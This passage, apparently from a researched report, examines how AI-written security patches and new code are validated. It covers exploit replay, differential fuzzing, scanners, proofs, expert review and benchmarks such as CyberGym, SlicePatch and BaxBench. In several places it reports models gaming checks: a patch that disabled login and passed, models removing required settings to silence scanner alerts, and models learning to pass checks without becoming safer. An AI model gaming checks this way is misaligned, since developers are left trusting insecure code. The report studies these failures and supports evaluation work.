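Testing agents with wrong guidance is reasonable, because bug reports sometimes misidentify the cause. Averaging those attempts with the others is harder to justify, since the result depends on how many misleading prompts the researchers chose to write. With 1Password's current figures, the success rate would be about 29% if one report in ten were misleading. The ban on testing seems less realistic, because an agent that can't run its patch can't discover that it doesn't work. Neither 1Password's post nor Wheeler's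 summary gives separate results for that ban or for higher reasoning settings. Repeating the experiment on the same flaws with correct information, testing allowed and more reasoning would show how much the original conditions lowered the success rate.

1Password has responded indirectly in a revised post, which doesn't name Trail of Bits but acknowledges feedback that its constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce" and suggests studying whether stronger verification would change the results. Ottenheimer had complained that the post's title left out the word "complex", which the current title includes. 1Password has also released all 6,480 patches, so critics can regrade them by their own standards.

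### What patching tools check before proposing a patch

The systems in DARPA's final validated patches mostly by exploit and by test suite. All seven rebuilt the program and reran at least one exploit, and six ran the project's tests. Most teams ran a larger set of exploits just before submission to catch incomplete repairs. Three used a language model to judge at least some patches, and two briefly fuzzed the patched program.

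Google's CodeMender agent writes patches for memory flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds in C and C++ projects. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, the agent examines the crash and the source code to find the root cause, exploring several explanations in parallel. Google then tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and leaves existing functions working. During the trial phase, engineers also read every patch before Google submits it to a project. Their review is important because the automated steps are again the two ordinary checks, whether the crash stops and whether existing functions still work.

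People also do much of the checking in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. According to the company, security engineers review the findings before they reach maintainers, then work with the projects on patches and tests. Trail of Bits reports that the first week covered 19 projects, including Python and the download tool cURL.

Anthropic gave 1Password its own recommendations after the FLAWED study. Anthropic argued that AI systems now generate patches faster than people can verify them, and that verification should depend on running the program rather than inspecting the code. It also recommended that experts who know the software remain the final reviewers for now.

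This review can take up much of the time that an AI patch saves. Each attempt in the FLAWED study cost only two to three dollars, including automated validation, but Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging a complex patch often requires as much understanding as writing one. At a success rate of 26%, a reviewer would read nearly four patches for each good one. Rerunning the supplied exploit first would reduce this only to about 3.3, assuming that Naik's 86% holds for all the patches and that every good patch stops the exploit. If 80% of the patches that pass the automatic checks were correct, as they were for the best agents on the competition's flaws, the reviewer would read 1.25 patches for each good one.

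The OpenSSF guide therefore advises developers not to assume that AI can correctly fix every flaw. Wheeler considers AI especially good at fixes confined to one line or a few neighbouring lines, once someone has told it what to fix, and weakest at fixes that are complex or require knowledge of the particular project.

Wheeler supports this advice with FLAWED's 26% and PatchBench's finding that agents solved roughly half the tasks. The guide says that FLAWED covers only complex flaws, but it describes PatchBench as covering a variety of C and C++ flaws and doesn't mention that all of them must be fixed somewhere other than where the program crashes. Both figures therefore probably understate how well AI handles the simple repairs that Wheeler recommends it for. Neither study measured how often the ordinary checks accept wrong patches for those simple repairs.

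## What can be checked when there is no exploit to run?

Nearly every check described so far starts from a working exploit, and many flaws don't have one. Often nobody has published an exploit, which is the main reason VulnRepairEval shrank from 448 CVEs to 23. In other cases an exploit exists, but the old program no longer builds, or the attack depends on timing and works only sometimes, like the one on runc.

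Some flaws also do harm without causing an error, so a sanitizer doesn't report them. A program that doesn't check permissions responds normally to unauthorized users. Data encrypted with a weak cipher still decrypts correctly, and breaking the cipher may take too long to use as a test. A page that leaks data returns a normal-looking reply, so the tester has to know which parts should have stayed secret.

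### A bias towards memory errors

Benchmarks keep the flaws that researchers can trigger, and most of those are memory errors. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the forerunner of CyberGym-E2E, collects 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. All of them came from OSS-Fuzz, and each makes a sanitizer stop the program. In 458 cases (30%), the program reads past the end of a block of memory it requested while running. The sanitizer reports fall into 28 types, none of which covers missing permission checks or weak ciphers.

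The researchers defend this choice by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity flaws. But those companies' browsers and operating systems are written largely in C and C++. A PHP web application has few memory errors of its own but many places where injection and permission flaws can occur.

Having an exploit doesn't guarantee that a flaw gets into a benchmark either. All the candidates for CyberGym-E2E had one, yet the figures that Shi and colleagues give for each stage imply that only about a fifth survived:

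| Stage | Flaws left | Main reasons for dropping a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | about 2,800 | |
| Find a clean official fix | about 1,400 | uninformative commit message, or unrelated changes in the same commit |
| Rebuild and rerun the exploit | about 1,200 | no vulnerable version found, or the exploit misbehaved |
| Get the project's tests running | about 800 | an AI agent couldn't compile or find the tests |
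| Expert review of the tests | 615 | tests failed or didn't cover the vulnerable code |

In the expanded set of 920 flaws, the median official fix changes seven lines in one file. Scores on such tasks are weak evidence of performance on flaws whose repair involves several parts of a program, like the six flaws in 1Password's study.

### AI-written exploits

If a flaw has no exploit, an AI agent may be able to write one. CyberGym measures how often agents succeed. In its main task, the agent receives the source code, a running copy of the vulnerable program and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. The agent submits inputs, sees how the program responds, and tries again. An exploit counts only if it triggers a sanitizer crash in the vulnerable version and none in the officially fixed one.

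Agents have become much better at this task. According to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by a security company, the best systems solved about 20% of the tasks in June 2025. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1% in April 2026, and several companies have since reported more than 90%. The post argues that small differences between top scores no longer mean much, because some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between a flaw's description, its patch and its crash report.

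The newest models may also have memorized some of CyberGym's flaws, which were all public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues tested four models from 2025 and found no significant difference in performance between flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. This comparison is impossible for models whose training data runs past April 2025, because CyberGym has no newer flaws.

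A maintainer with a new report can apply only half of CyberGym's rule, because there is no official fix yet. The maintainer can confirm that the exploit crashes the vulnerable version, but must then compare the crash report with the description to check that the exploit triggered the reported flaw. Agents often trigger a different one. In the CyberGym experiments, 759 exploits also crashed the officially fixed version, usually for that reason.

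In 18 cases, across 15 projects, the exploit crashed the patched version because the official fix was incomplete. The researchers found these cases by looking for crash reports that closely resembled the original one, then checking the causes by hand. CyberGym's rule had counted these exploits as failures because they crashed the "fixed" version, so the researchers replaced that version with the first one that fully fixed the flaw. The 18 cases don't show how common incomplete fixes are, since the agents were trying to reproduce the old flaw, not to get around its fix.

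Benchmark builders have an advantage over maintainers because they can show the agent the official fix. GPT-4.1 solved 9.4% of the tasks when given only the description, and 17.1% when also given the crash location and the official fix. Benchmark builders could therefore use AI to include some of the flaws they now leave out for lack of an exploit, provided the program still builds.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a run in which AI agents validated and patched 948 Linux kernel flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. The system had identified 1,724 flaws, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), so 776 (45%) had no exploit that gave full control. A maintainer could still test patches for some of those with an input that only triggers the error, because triggering a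 crash is easier than taking control.

Agents do much worse when they can't read the code. BB Arena (2026), a benchmark from a company that sells security training data, gives them 100 exercises on web applications and APIs without source code or hints. The best model in late November, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. Agents would probably do better at validating patches, because a maintainer can give them both the source code and the report.

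### Replaying exploits against PHP applications

Web applications often have an exploit but no usable test suite. Wang and Meng found this in many of the 12 PHP applications they studied in *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*. Their repair system, SlicePatch, uses the exploit both to find the flaw and to check the patch.

SlicePatch replays the exploit on the vulnerable application and records which code runs. It then works backwards from the dangerous operation and keeps only the functions that can affect it. For OpenEMR, a medical records system, this reduced 1.8 million lines of code to about 1,500, which SlicePatch gave to a language model to repair.

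To check a patch, SlicePatch replays the exploit again. If the attack fails, the system runs the vulnerable and patched applications side by side and sends both the same requests for an hour, varying the exploit's address and parameters. The patch has to meet three conditions:

- No variant of the attack works on the patched application.
- The patch causes no new PHP errors.
- Both applications give the same reply to harmless requests, apart from details such as timestamps.

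When a patch fails, the model receives the evidence and tries again. With GPT-5, SlicePatch repaired 91 of 96 flaws, compared with 80 when the researchers turned off the side-by-side comparison. The table shows what happened to all the patches:

| Result | GPT-5 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Original exploit still worked | 204 | 4,502 |
| An exploit variant worked | 25 | 592 |
| New PHP error | 26 | 862 |
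| Harmless request got a different reply | 1 | 1,046 |
| Accepted | 91 | 566 |

The comparison caught 35.7% of all rejected patches. Wang and Meng write that without it, "over one-third of seemingly correct patches" would have gone through, but the total behind that figure includes patches that had already failed the replay. Among patches that stopped the original exploit, the comparison rejected 2,500 of 3,066 (82%), assuming that SlicePatch stopped at the first patch it accepted for each flaw. Repeated attempts by two weak models, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o, account for 70% of those rejections. For GPT-5, the comparison rejected 52 of 143 patches (36%), and half of the rejected patches had caused a PHP error. An ordinary request after the replay would probably have exposed most of those errors.

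In two applications, the comparison rejected correct patches because earlier requests had changed one copy's database or permissions but not the other's. It also accepted a patch for Piwigo, a photo gallery, that had disabled the login page. The testing tool spent the whole hour trying to log in, found no successful attack, and recorded a pass. Persistent login failures now count as failed validation.

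The comparison uses the vulnerable program as its standard, so it can also reject a fix that rightly changes the program's behaviour, as the developers' fix for mruby did.

SlicePatch makes up for missing tests, but it still needs a working exploit. It also handles only SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser.

### Rescanning the patched code

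A static analyser looks for flaws without running the program. For injection flaws, it traces user input to operations where that input could do harm. To validate a patch, a developer scans the program before and after the change. The first scan has to report the flaw, because an analyser that misses it will also report nothing after a useless patch.

Unlike an exploit, the analyser isn't limited to one input. In the customer lookup, it would probably still warn about the exact-match rule, since the typed text becomes part of the query. It might also warn about the apostrophe rule, even though that rule stops the attack, unless someone had configured it to treat such filters as safe. That setting could make it accept a filter that doesn't work.

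PHP makes the tracing harder because a program can choose which file, class or function to use while it runs. An analyser raises false alarms if it allows for every possible choice and misses real routes if it ignores some. Wang and Meng say static analysis of PHP has a high false-positive rate but don't give a figure.

The experiments measured two related tasks. WAP, a repair tool based on static analysis, fixed only 34 of the 96 flaws (35%), although the researchers told it which files were vulnerable. SlicePatch, which searches for the flaw using static analysis, the recorded exploit and a language model, failed to find it in 21 of 114 attempts (18%). Sixteen of those failures were in phpMyAdmin, a database administration tool, where only one attempt succeeded.

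Neither figure is the error rate of a rescan, because WAP may have detected some flaws and then repaired them badly, and SlicePatch had an exploit to guide it. Researchers could measure that rate directly by scanning patches already judged by other means, such as those from PatchBench. They would count how often the warning disappears although the flaw remains, and how often it persists after a correct repair.

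### Proving that an error cannot occur

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Take the earlier example of a list with ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, and suppose that a patch rejects any position below 0 or above 9 before reading the list. For any whole number $p$, the program reads an entry only if

$$\neg(p < 0 \lor p \ge 10) \iff 0 \le p \le 9$$

All ten of those entries exist, so no request can make this function read outside the list. If the patch checked only for $p \ge 10$ and positions could be negative, the proof would fail at $p=-1$. An exploit that tried to read entry 500 would not reveal the missing check for negative positions. The first XFS fix had a similar mistake.

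The proof assumes that the list still has ten entries when the program reads it, so no other part of the program may shorten it after the check. It also assumes that the compiler translates the code faithfully. Any other function that reads the list needs its own proof. Each proof covers only the property in question, so developers still need to check that the program works as intended.

*Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) gives an invented example of a false assumption. Developers prove that a program can run any safe data without revealing secrets, changing protected files or gaining extra privileges. The program then downloads data from trusted websites and runs it. If an attacker takes over one of those sites, the data may no longer be safe. The proof is still valid, but it only covers safe data.

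### Who may see a patient's records?

Saxe argues more broadly that no specification fully captures what people want a program to do. In another invented example, a hospital allows only doctors who are US citizens to see patients' records, but its program also gives access to nurse practitioners who are citizens. The rule may not appear anywhere in the program, so even a perfect analysis of the code couldn't find the mistake.

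Exploit-based validation still works here once somebody has stated the rule. The tester logs in as a nurse practitioner who is a citizen and requests a record. Before the patch, the program shows the record, and afterwards it denies the request. But if the hospital had meant to include nurse practitioners, the same request would be normal use, and the patch would have broken the program. Nobody has to make this decision for a memory error. No program should read outside its own data, so a sanitizer can apply the same rule to every program.

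The exploit also tests only one forbidden request. A patch could shut out nurse practitioners but accidentally admit doctors who aren't citizens.

The argument is a bigger problem for test-based validation. If the developers didn't know the rule, their existing suite probably either has no test for nurse practitioners and accepts a patch that does nothing, or has a test that requires the program to let them in and rejects the correct patch.

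So neither the exploit nor the test suite can prove that a patch enforces the right rules. But the exploit still has a narrower use that Saxe's argument doesn't affect. Once someone with authority has forbidden an action, rerunning the exploit shows whether the program still allows it. The old tests can show that other agreed behaviour still works, but they can't check a rule that nobody had stated when the developers wrote them.

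Saxe also points out that modern programs depend on other organisations' systems, whose code isn't shared, so a tester might have to replace the hospital's login service with an imitation. The exploit's failure would then be evidence about the real system only if the imitation treated job titles and citizenship as the real service does.

Saxe regards memory errors as the easy case because fixing them takes little knowledge of what the software is for. Benchmarks made up of memory errors therefore mostly don't test that knowledge, and high scores on them may not carry over to permission flaws.

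### What an expert adds, and at what cost

An expert who knows the hospital can find out what the rule is, which none of the automated substitutes can do. Experts can also review patches for flaws that nobody can reproduce, but they make mistakes. Li and Paxson estimated that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete, which is a rough minimum for how often experienced developers accept a patch that leaves part of the flaw open.

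Even preparing the checks can take hours of expensive expert time. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which security experts took about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. Running a 2025 model on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks cost about $3,000, or $2 per task. At that price, the 17.9% success rate of the best model in that setting works out to about $11 per working exploit.

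Shi and colleagues found that the slowest part of building CyberGym-E2E was having experts check whether the tests covered the vulnerable code. This check was necessary, since the experts rejected 26% of the cases that AI agents had prepared. It therefore makes sense to have agents attempt the exploits, and to save experts for deciding what the program should allow and reading patches that nobody can test by running them.

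### Reporting the cases that nobody can run

A benchmark should report how many flaws it started with and how many it dropped at each stage, as Shi and colleagues do. It should also break these numbers down by type of flaw. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the researchers dropped a few flaws of every type or nearly all the permission flaws.

The remaining cases should appear in the results as untested, not as failures. If a system repairs $s$ of $N$ flaws and $u$ are untested, its true success rate lies in the range

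$$\frac{s}{N} \le \text{success rate} \le \frac{s+u}{N}$$

The best score in the original PatchEval study, 53 of 230 flaws (23%), leaves out the 770 flaws without a running environment. Even if every test verdict was right, the success rate for all 1,000 flaws could be anywhere from 5.3% to 82.3%.

Static analysis, proofs, language-model judges or expert review can narrow that range, but a benchmark should report their results in separate columns. For each method, it should report false acceptances and false rejections on the flaws that the benchmark can also test by execution. It should give these error rates separately for each type of flaw, because a method that works for buffer overflows may fail for permission checks. If the benchmark can't test any flaws of a given type by execution, it should list the method's error rate for that type as unknown. For permission flaws, it should also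 state the rule that the graders applied and who decided it.

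## Should code that AI writes from scratch be tested by attack?

A program an AI system has just written has no exploit to rerun, because nobody has attacked it yet. The evaluator has to choose the attacks, and a pass means only that those attacks failed. Suppose the company had asked an agent to write the customer lookup from scratch. An evaluator would almost certainly try SQL injection, but might not think to check whether a trainee can open another branch's customer records.

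Unlike a patch, new code has no earlier version to attack for comparison, so an attack may fail because the program is safe, because it is broken, or because the attack was never suited to it.

Benchmarks of secure code generation reduce these problems by specifying the program closely enough that researchers can write the tests and attacks in advance. According to *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), such benchmarks began with short snippets, which scanners or people judged. They then moved to whole applications, and later to tasks in real repositories, with researchers running and attacking the code in both.

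### BaxBench

*BaxBench* (2025) asks a model to write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server and answers requests. It has 28 scenarios, each of which the model must build in 14 different web frameworks, for 392 tasks in all. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, explain the design. Each scenario describes the application in words and lists the requests it must answer, with their inputs and outputs. The model decides everything else. Grading then goes as follows:

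1. The evaluator starts the application in a container.
2. Functional tests send ordinary requests and check the replies.
3. Exploits send hostile requests and look for their effects. Security experts wrote these exploits separately for each scenario.
4. The task counts as a success only if the application passes every functional test and no exploit works.

The tests and exploits mostly use requests defined in the specification, so they work on both a Python application and a Rust one. The evaluator can also inspect the application's files, database, memory use and processing time, which helps detect attacks whose effects don't appear in a reply.

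The models in the original study are out of date, but researchers still use the tasks. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-flash three times on 84 of the Python tasks. The model produced a working application in 65.9% of attempts, and in 38.9% of attempts the application also resisted every exploit.

### Joint and conditional scores

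Those results allow two different statements about security. The joint score is the share of all tasks for which the model's program both works and resists the attacks. The conditional score is the share of working programs that are insecure. If $F$ is the share of tasks with a working program, $J$ the joint score and $V$ the conditional score, then

$$V = 1-\frac{J}{F} \qquad\text{and}\qquad J = F\,(1-V)$$

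For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, $V$ is 41%. A higher joint score is better, while a higher conditional score is worse.

The two can move differently when someone tries to make a model's code safer. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes a run of BaxBench's 28 scenarios in a single framework, with and without a system that supplied security requirements to the model:

| | No security guidance | Security requirements supplied |
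|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 26 | 21 |
| Working and secure | 17 | 18 |
| Working but insecure | 9 | 3 |
| Joint score | 17/28 = 61% | 18/28 = 64% |
| Conditional score | 9/26 = 35% | 3/21 = 14% |

The conditional score fell by more than half, but the model produced only one more program that was both working and secure. The guidance may have made few programs safer. If all five programs that stopped working had been insecure, only one of the other four insecure programs needed to become secure to produce these numbers. The published counts don't show whether this happened, and with 28 scenarios, chance could also explain part of the change.

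The joint score is the better headline figure because a model can't raise it by writing programs that don't work. The conditional score matters more to someone who has a program that passes its tests and wants to know how likely it is to be insecure. A benchmark should report both, along with the functional score.

### SusVibes: features that people once got wrong

BaxBench applications are written from scratch, but much programming involves adding features to an existing project. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 such features in Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and accepting the AI system's code with little review.

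Each task starts from a commit in which developers fixed a security flaw. The researchers go back to the version just before the fix and use an agent to remove the whole feature that contained the flaw. Another agent then writes a request that describes what the feature should do but doesn't mention security. The agent under test has to write the feature, and the researchers grade its code with the project's functional tests and security tests from the commit that fixed the flaw.

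To make up for the missing before-and-after comparison, they keep a task only if three known versions of the project give the right results:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature removed | fail | fail |
| Developers' vulnerable feature | pass | fail |
| Developers' repaired feature | pass | pass |

The second row shows that the functional tests can't detect the flaw, and the third shows that a secure solution exists. But a security test, like a maintainer's test for a patch, may accept only the developers' own solution. Zhao and colleagues therefore reviewed all the security tests by hand and revised those that depended too closely on one implementation.

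SWE-agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote a working feature for 106 of the 186 tasks, but only 22 of those features were secure. That gives a joint score (the share of all tasks with a working and secure feature) of 11.8% and a conditional score (the share of working features that were insecure) of 79%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent wrote 34 working features, of which 12 were secure, for a joint score of 6.5% and a conditional score of 65%. Claude produced more features that were both working and secure, but a working feature from Gemini was more likely to be secure.

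Zhao and colleagues compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved, to check whether Gemini looked safer only because it solved easier tasks. On those shared tasks, 30.4% of Gemini's features were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude's, averaged over three agent programs.

### The agents of 2026

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each vulnerability, the agent had to rewrite a function, a whole file, or a larger part of the project. The last column below is 100% minus the published share of secure programs.

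| Model | Working | Working and secure (joint) | Working programs that are insecure (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

Kimi K3 has the highest functional score and the lowest joint score. GLM-5.3 has a higher joint score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro only because it wrote more working programs. The two models' working programs were equally likely to be insecure.

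In one task, all six models wrote code that passed the same 12 functional tests, but two of the six programs were vulnerable to attack. The task was to write a service that attaches storage to a computer by running the system's `mount` command. Four models supplied the command's arguments as a list, which is safe. The other two joined them into one line of text for the system's command interpreter, so an attacker could add a semicolon and a second command.

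These percentages don't estimate how often AI-written code is insecure in everyday use, because every task covers code that developers once wrote insecurely, and the researchers favoured flaws with large fixes in large projects. Some of the researchers work on the Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and task descriptions, although it finished only third on the joint score.

The tasks also didn't ask for secure code. When the researchers added one sentence asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint score rose by just 1.1 points. A benchmark without the reminder is a useful measure of what careless users get, but it understates what some models can do.

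### Scanning new code instead

A static scanner takes much less effort to use than a set of exploits, because it reads the code without running it and applies the same rules to every program. The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, which sells such scanning, gives an average security pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. GPT-5.5 leads the 11 newest models with 68%, and six of the others score between 50% and 53%. Veracode says the average has barely changed from 55% in its first report.

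The average depends heavily on which flaws Veracode tests for. It covers four types, and Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a 15% pass rate for one of them, cross-site scripting. If the four types had equal weight, the other three would average about 70%. The same summary also reports how often the code is syntactically correct. Such code may still not do its job, so these figures don't show what share of the code both works and is secure, or what share of the working code is secure.

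Lunghi and colleagues compared the verdicts of scanners, mainly Semgrep, with BaxBench's exploits. Their percentages for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's 166 working applications correspond to these counts:

| | An exploit worked | No exploit worked |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner raised an alert | 22 | 35 |
| Scanner raised no alert | 46 | 63 |

Accepting only the applications without an alert would have let through 46 of the 68 exploitable ones and rejected 35 of the 98 that resisted every exploit. The alerts were not useful for identifying exploitable applications here, since 39% of the applications with an alert were exploitable, compared with 42% of those without one.

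Scanners accept exploitable code because many flaws don't match a recognisable pattern. A missing permission check, for instance, leaves no suspicious line to find. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) calls code "static-pass dynamic-fail" when scanners report no problems but a running exploit breaks it.

Scanners also raise alerts about patterns that are harmless in a particular program. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from outside its container so that the tests can reach it. Semgrep's rule against this setting produced the most alerts on these tasks. Lunghi and colleagues chose BaxBench partly because of this conflict, so the result is unusually bad for the scanner. A company could turn the rule off, but the scanner would still miss the 46 exploitable applications.

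A working exploit avoids both of these mistakes for the flaw it tests, because it causes the harm that a scanner only predicts from how the code looks. An exploit test can still fail good code if it checks for the wrong effect, or if the evaluator has forbidden something the program should allow. Some of the 35 apparent false alarms may also be real flaws that none of BaxBench's exploits tested.

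A scanner can estimate the share of secure programs roughly correctly and still often misjudge individual programs. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 AI-written samples and found 61% of them secure. Semgrep rated 60% secure, but only 65% of its verdicts matched those of the human reviewers. Labeling every sample secure would have matched 61%.

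### When a model tries to satisfy the scanner

Lunghi and colleagues also passed Semgrep's alerts to the models as they wrote. The prompt told the models to give priority to the task, but in 79 of 83 cases they followed the alert about outside connections and removed the required setting. The applications then became unreachable, so the functional tests failed and so did the attacks. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the results were:

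| | No alerts passed on | Alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that an exploit broke | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Working applications | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Joint score | 38.9% | 28.6% |
| Conditional score | 41% | 40% |

The model produced fewer applications that were both working and secure (the joint score), and the working ones were no safer than before (the conditional score). Someone who counted only successful attacks would have reported an improvement.

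### Arguments for and against relying on attacks

The best reason to attack new code is that functional success has been a poor guide to its security. Functional success doesn't distinguish the two versions of the mount service, and Kimi K3 ranked first by that measure on a set of tasks where its working code was the least secure. In an April 2026 example from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a security company's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had a functional score of 84.9% in the coding program Cursor and 62.6% in Codex, but its security score hardly changed, at 24.0% and 22.4%.

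Attacks should not be the only measure, mainly because they can miss flaws. Von Arx and colleagues built a system in which AI models write the functional tests and exploits for a scenario. On BaxBench's own scenarios, the system's exploits lowered the estimate of how many programs were secure, which means that BaxBench's expert-written exploits had missed some insecure programs. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) raises a related objection to benchmarks that look only for a predefined flaw, since an agent may avoid that flaw and introduce another.

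As in the hospital example, attacks can test only rules that somebody has stated. In one task from Wu and colleagues, a program called LocalAI had to fetch a file from a user-supplied address. All six models wrote code that could read any file on the server, including its list of user accounts. The task description didn't specify which files were off limits, and none of the functional tests requested a forbidden one. The benchmark caught the flaw because developers had already fixed it in the real program. For a new application, the evaluator would have had to think of the rule.

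Developers can also train or prompt a model to resist the attacks that a benchmark is known to contain. BaxBench has an optional reminder written to match its tests. In the run with 28 scenarios described earlier, that reminder raised the number of working and secure programs from 17 to 23. *SecPI* (2026) describes training models on 6,776 tasks in BaxBench's format before testing them on BaxBench. The purpose was to teach the models an unfamiliar format. The comparison models had the same training, so the comparison is fair, but the scores aren't comparable with those of models that had no such practice.

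Evidence from scanners suggests that models can learn to pass a check without writing much safer code. On another set of Python tasks, Lunghi and colleagues found that methods guided by a scanner significantly increased the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. When a language model that the researchers had checked against human experts judged the programs, the share that were both working and secure rose significantly in only two comparisons. Models could also learn to pass a fixed set of exploit tests without writing much safer code, although they would at least have to stop real attacks to do so.

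New, secret attacks are the obvious remedy, and they have become cheap to produce. Von Arx and colleagues built a system that creates a scenario in under two hours for less than $4. A person then needs about 15 minutes to check it, compared with three hours to write one by hand. However, AI-written attacks may miss the same vulnerabilities that the AI systems being tested miss.

Evaluators should attack new code and count any successful attack as a failure. If the code withstands the attacks, they shouldn't call it secure without naming the types of attack they tried. They can use scanners and expert review to look for vulnerabilities those attacks don't cover. Scanner alerts are often wrong, so it is better to investigate them than to treat them as verdicts.

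### What carries over from patching

As in patch testing, the evaluator has to confirm that the program works, hide the grading attacks from the model, and try each attack on a known insecure version and a secure one. Wu and colleagues also check for security tests that inspect a program's text instead of its behavior. They paste the official fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which doesn't change how it runs, and drop the task if the result passes the security tests. Some of their original tests accepted such programs.

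Some methods for validating patches don't work for code written from scratch. PatchBench can require a patched program to give the same output as the official repair because both started from the same code, but two independently written backends may reasonably differ in anything the specification leaves open. There is also no existing test suite to show what the program should keep doing, so someone has to write the functional tests from the specification. Passing the attack tests also means less than it does for a patch, because the new code may never have been vulnerable to the chosen attacks.

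The original exploit is still useful when an agent rewrites code that once had a flaw. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed the code around 20 known memory flaws in C and C++ projects, asked agents to write it again, and ran the original exploits on the results. They also varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the old flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it wasn't. Across five models, the average gap was 35 percentage points.

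The researchers tested functionality only by checking that the project still compiled, so code that did nothing could have counted as a success. This probably affects the scores more than the comparison between the two conditions, because both used the same check.
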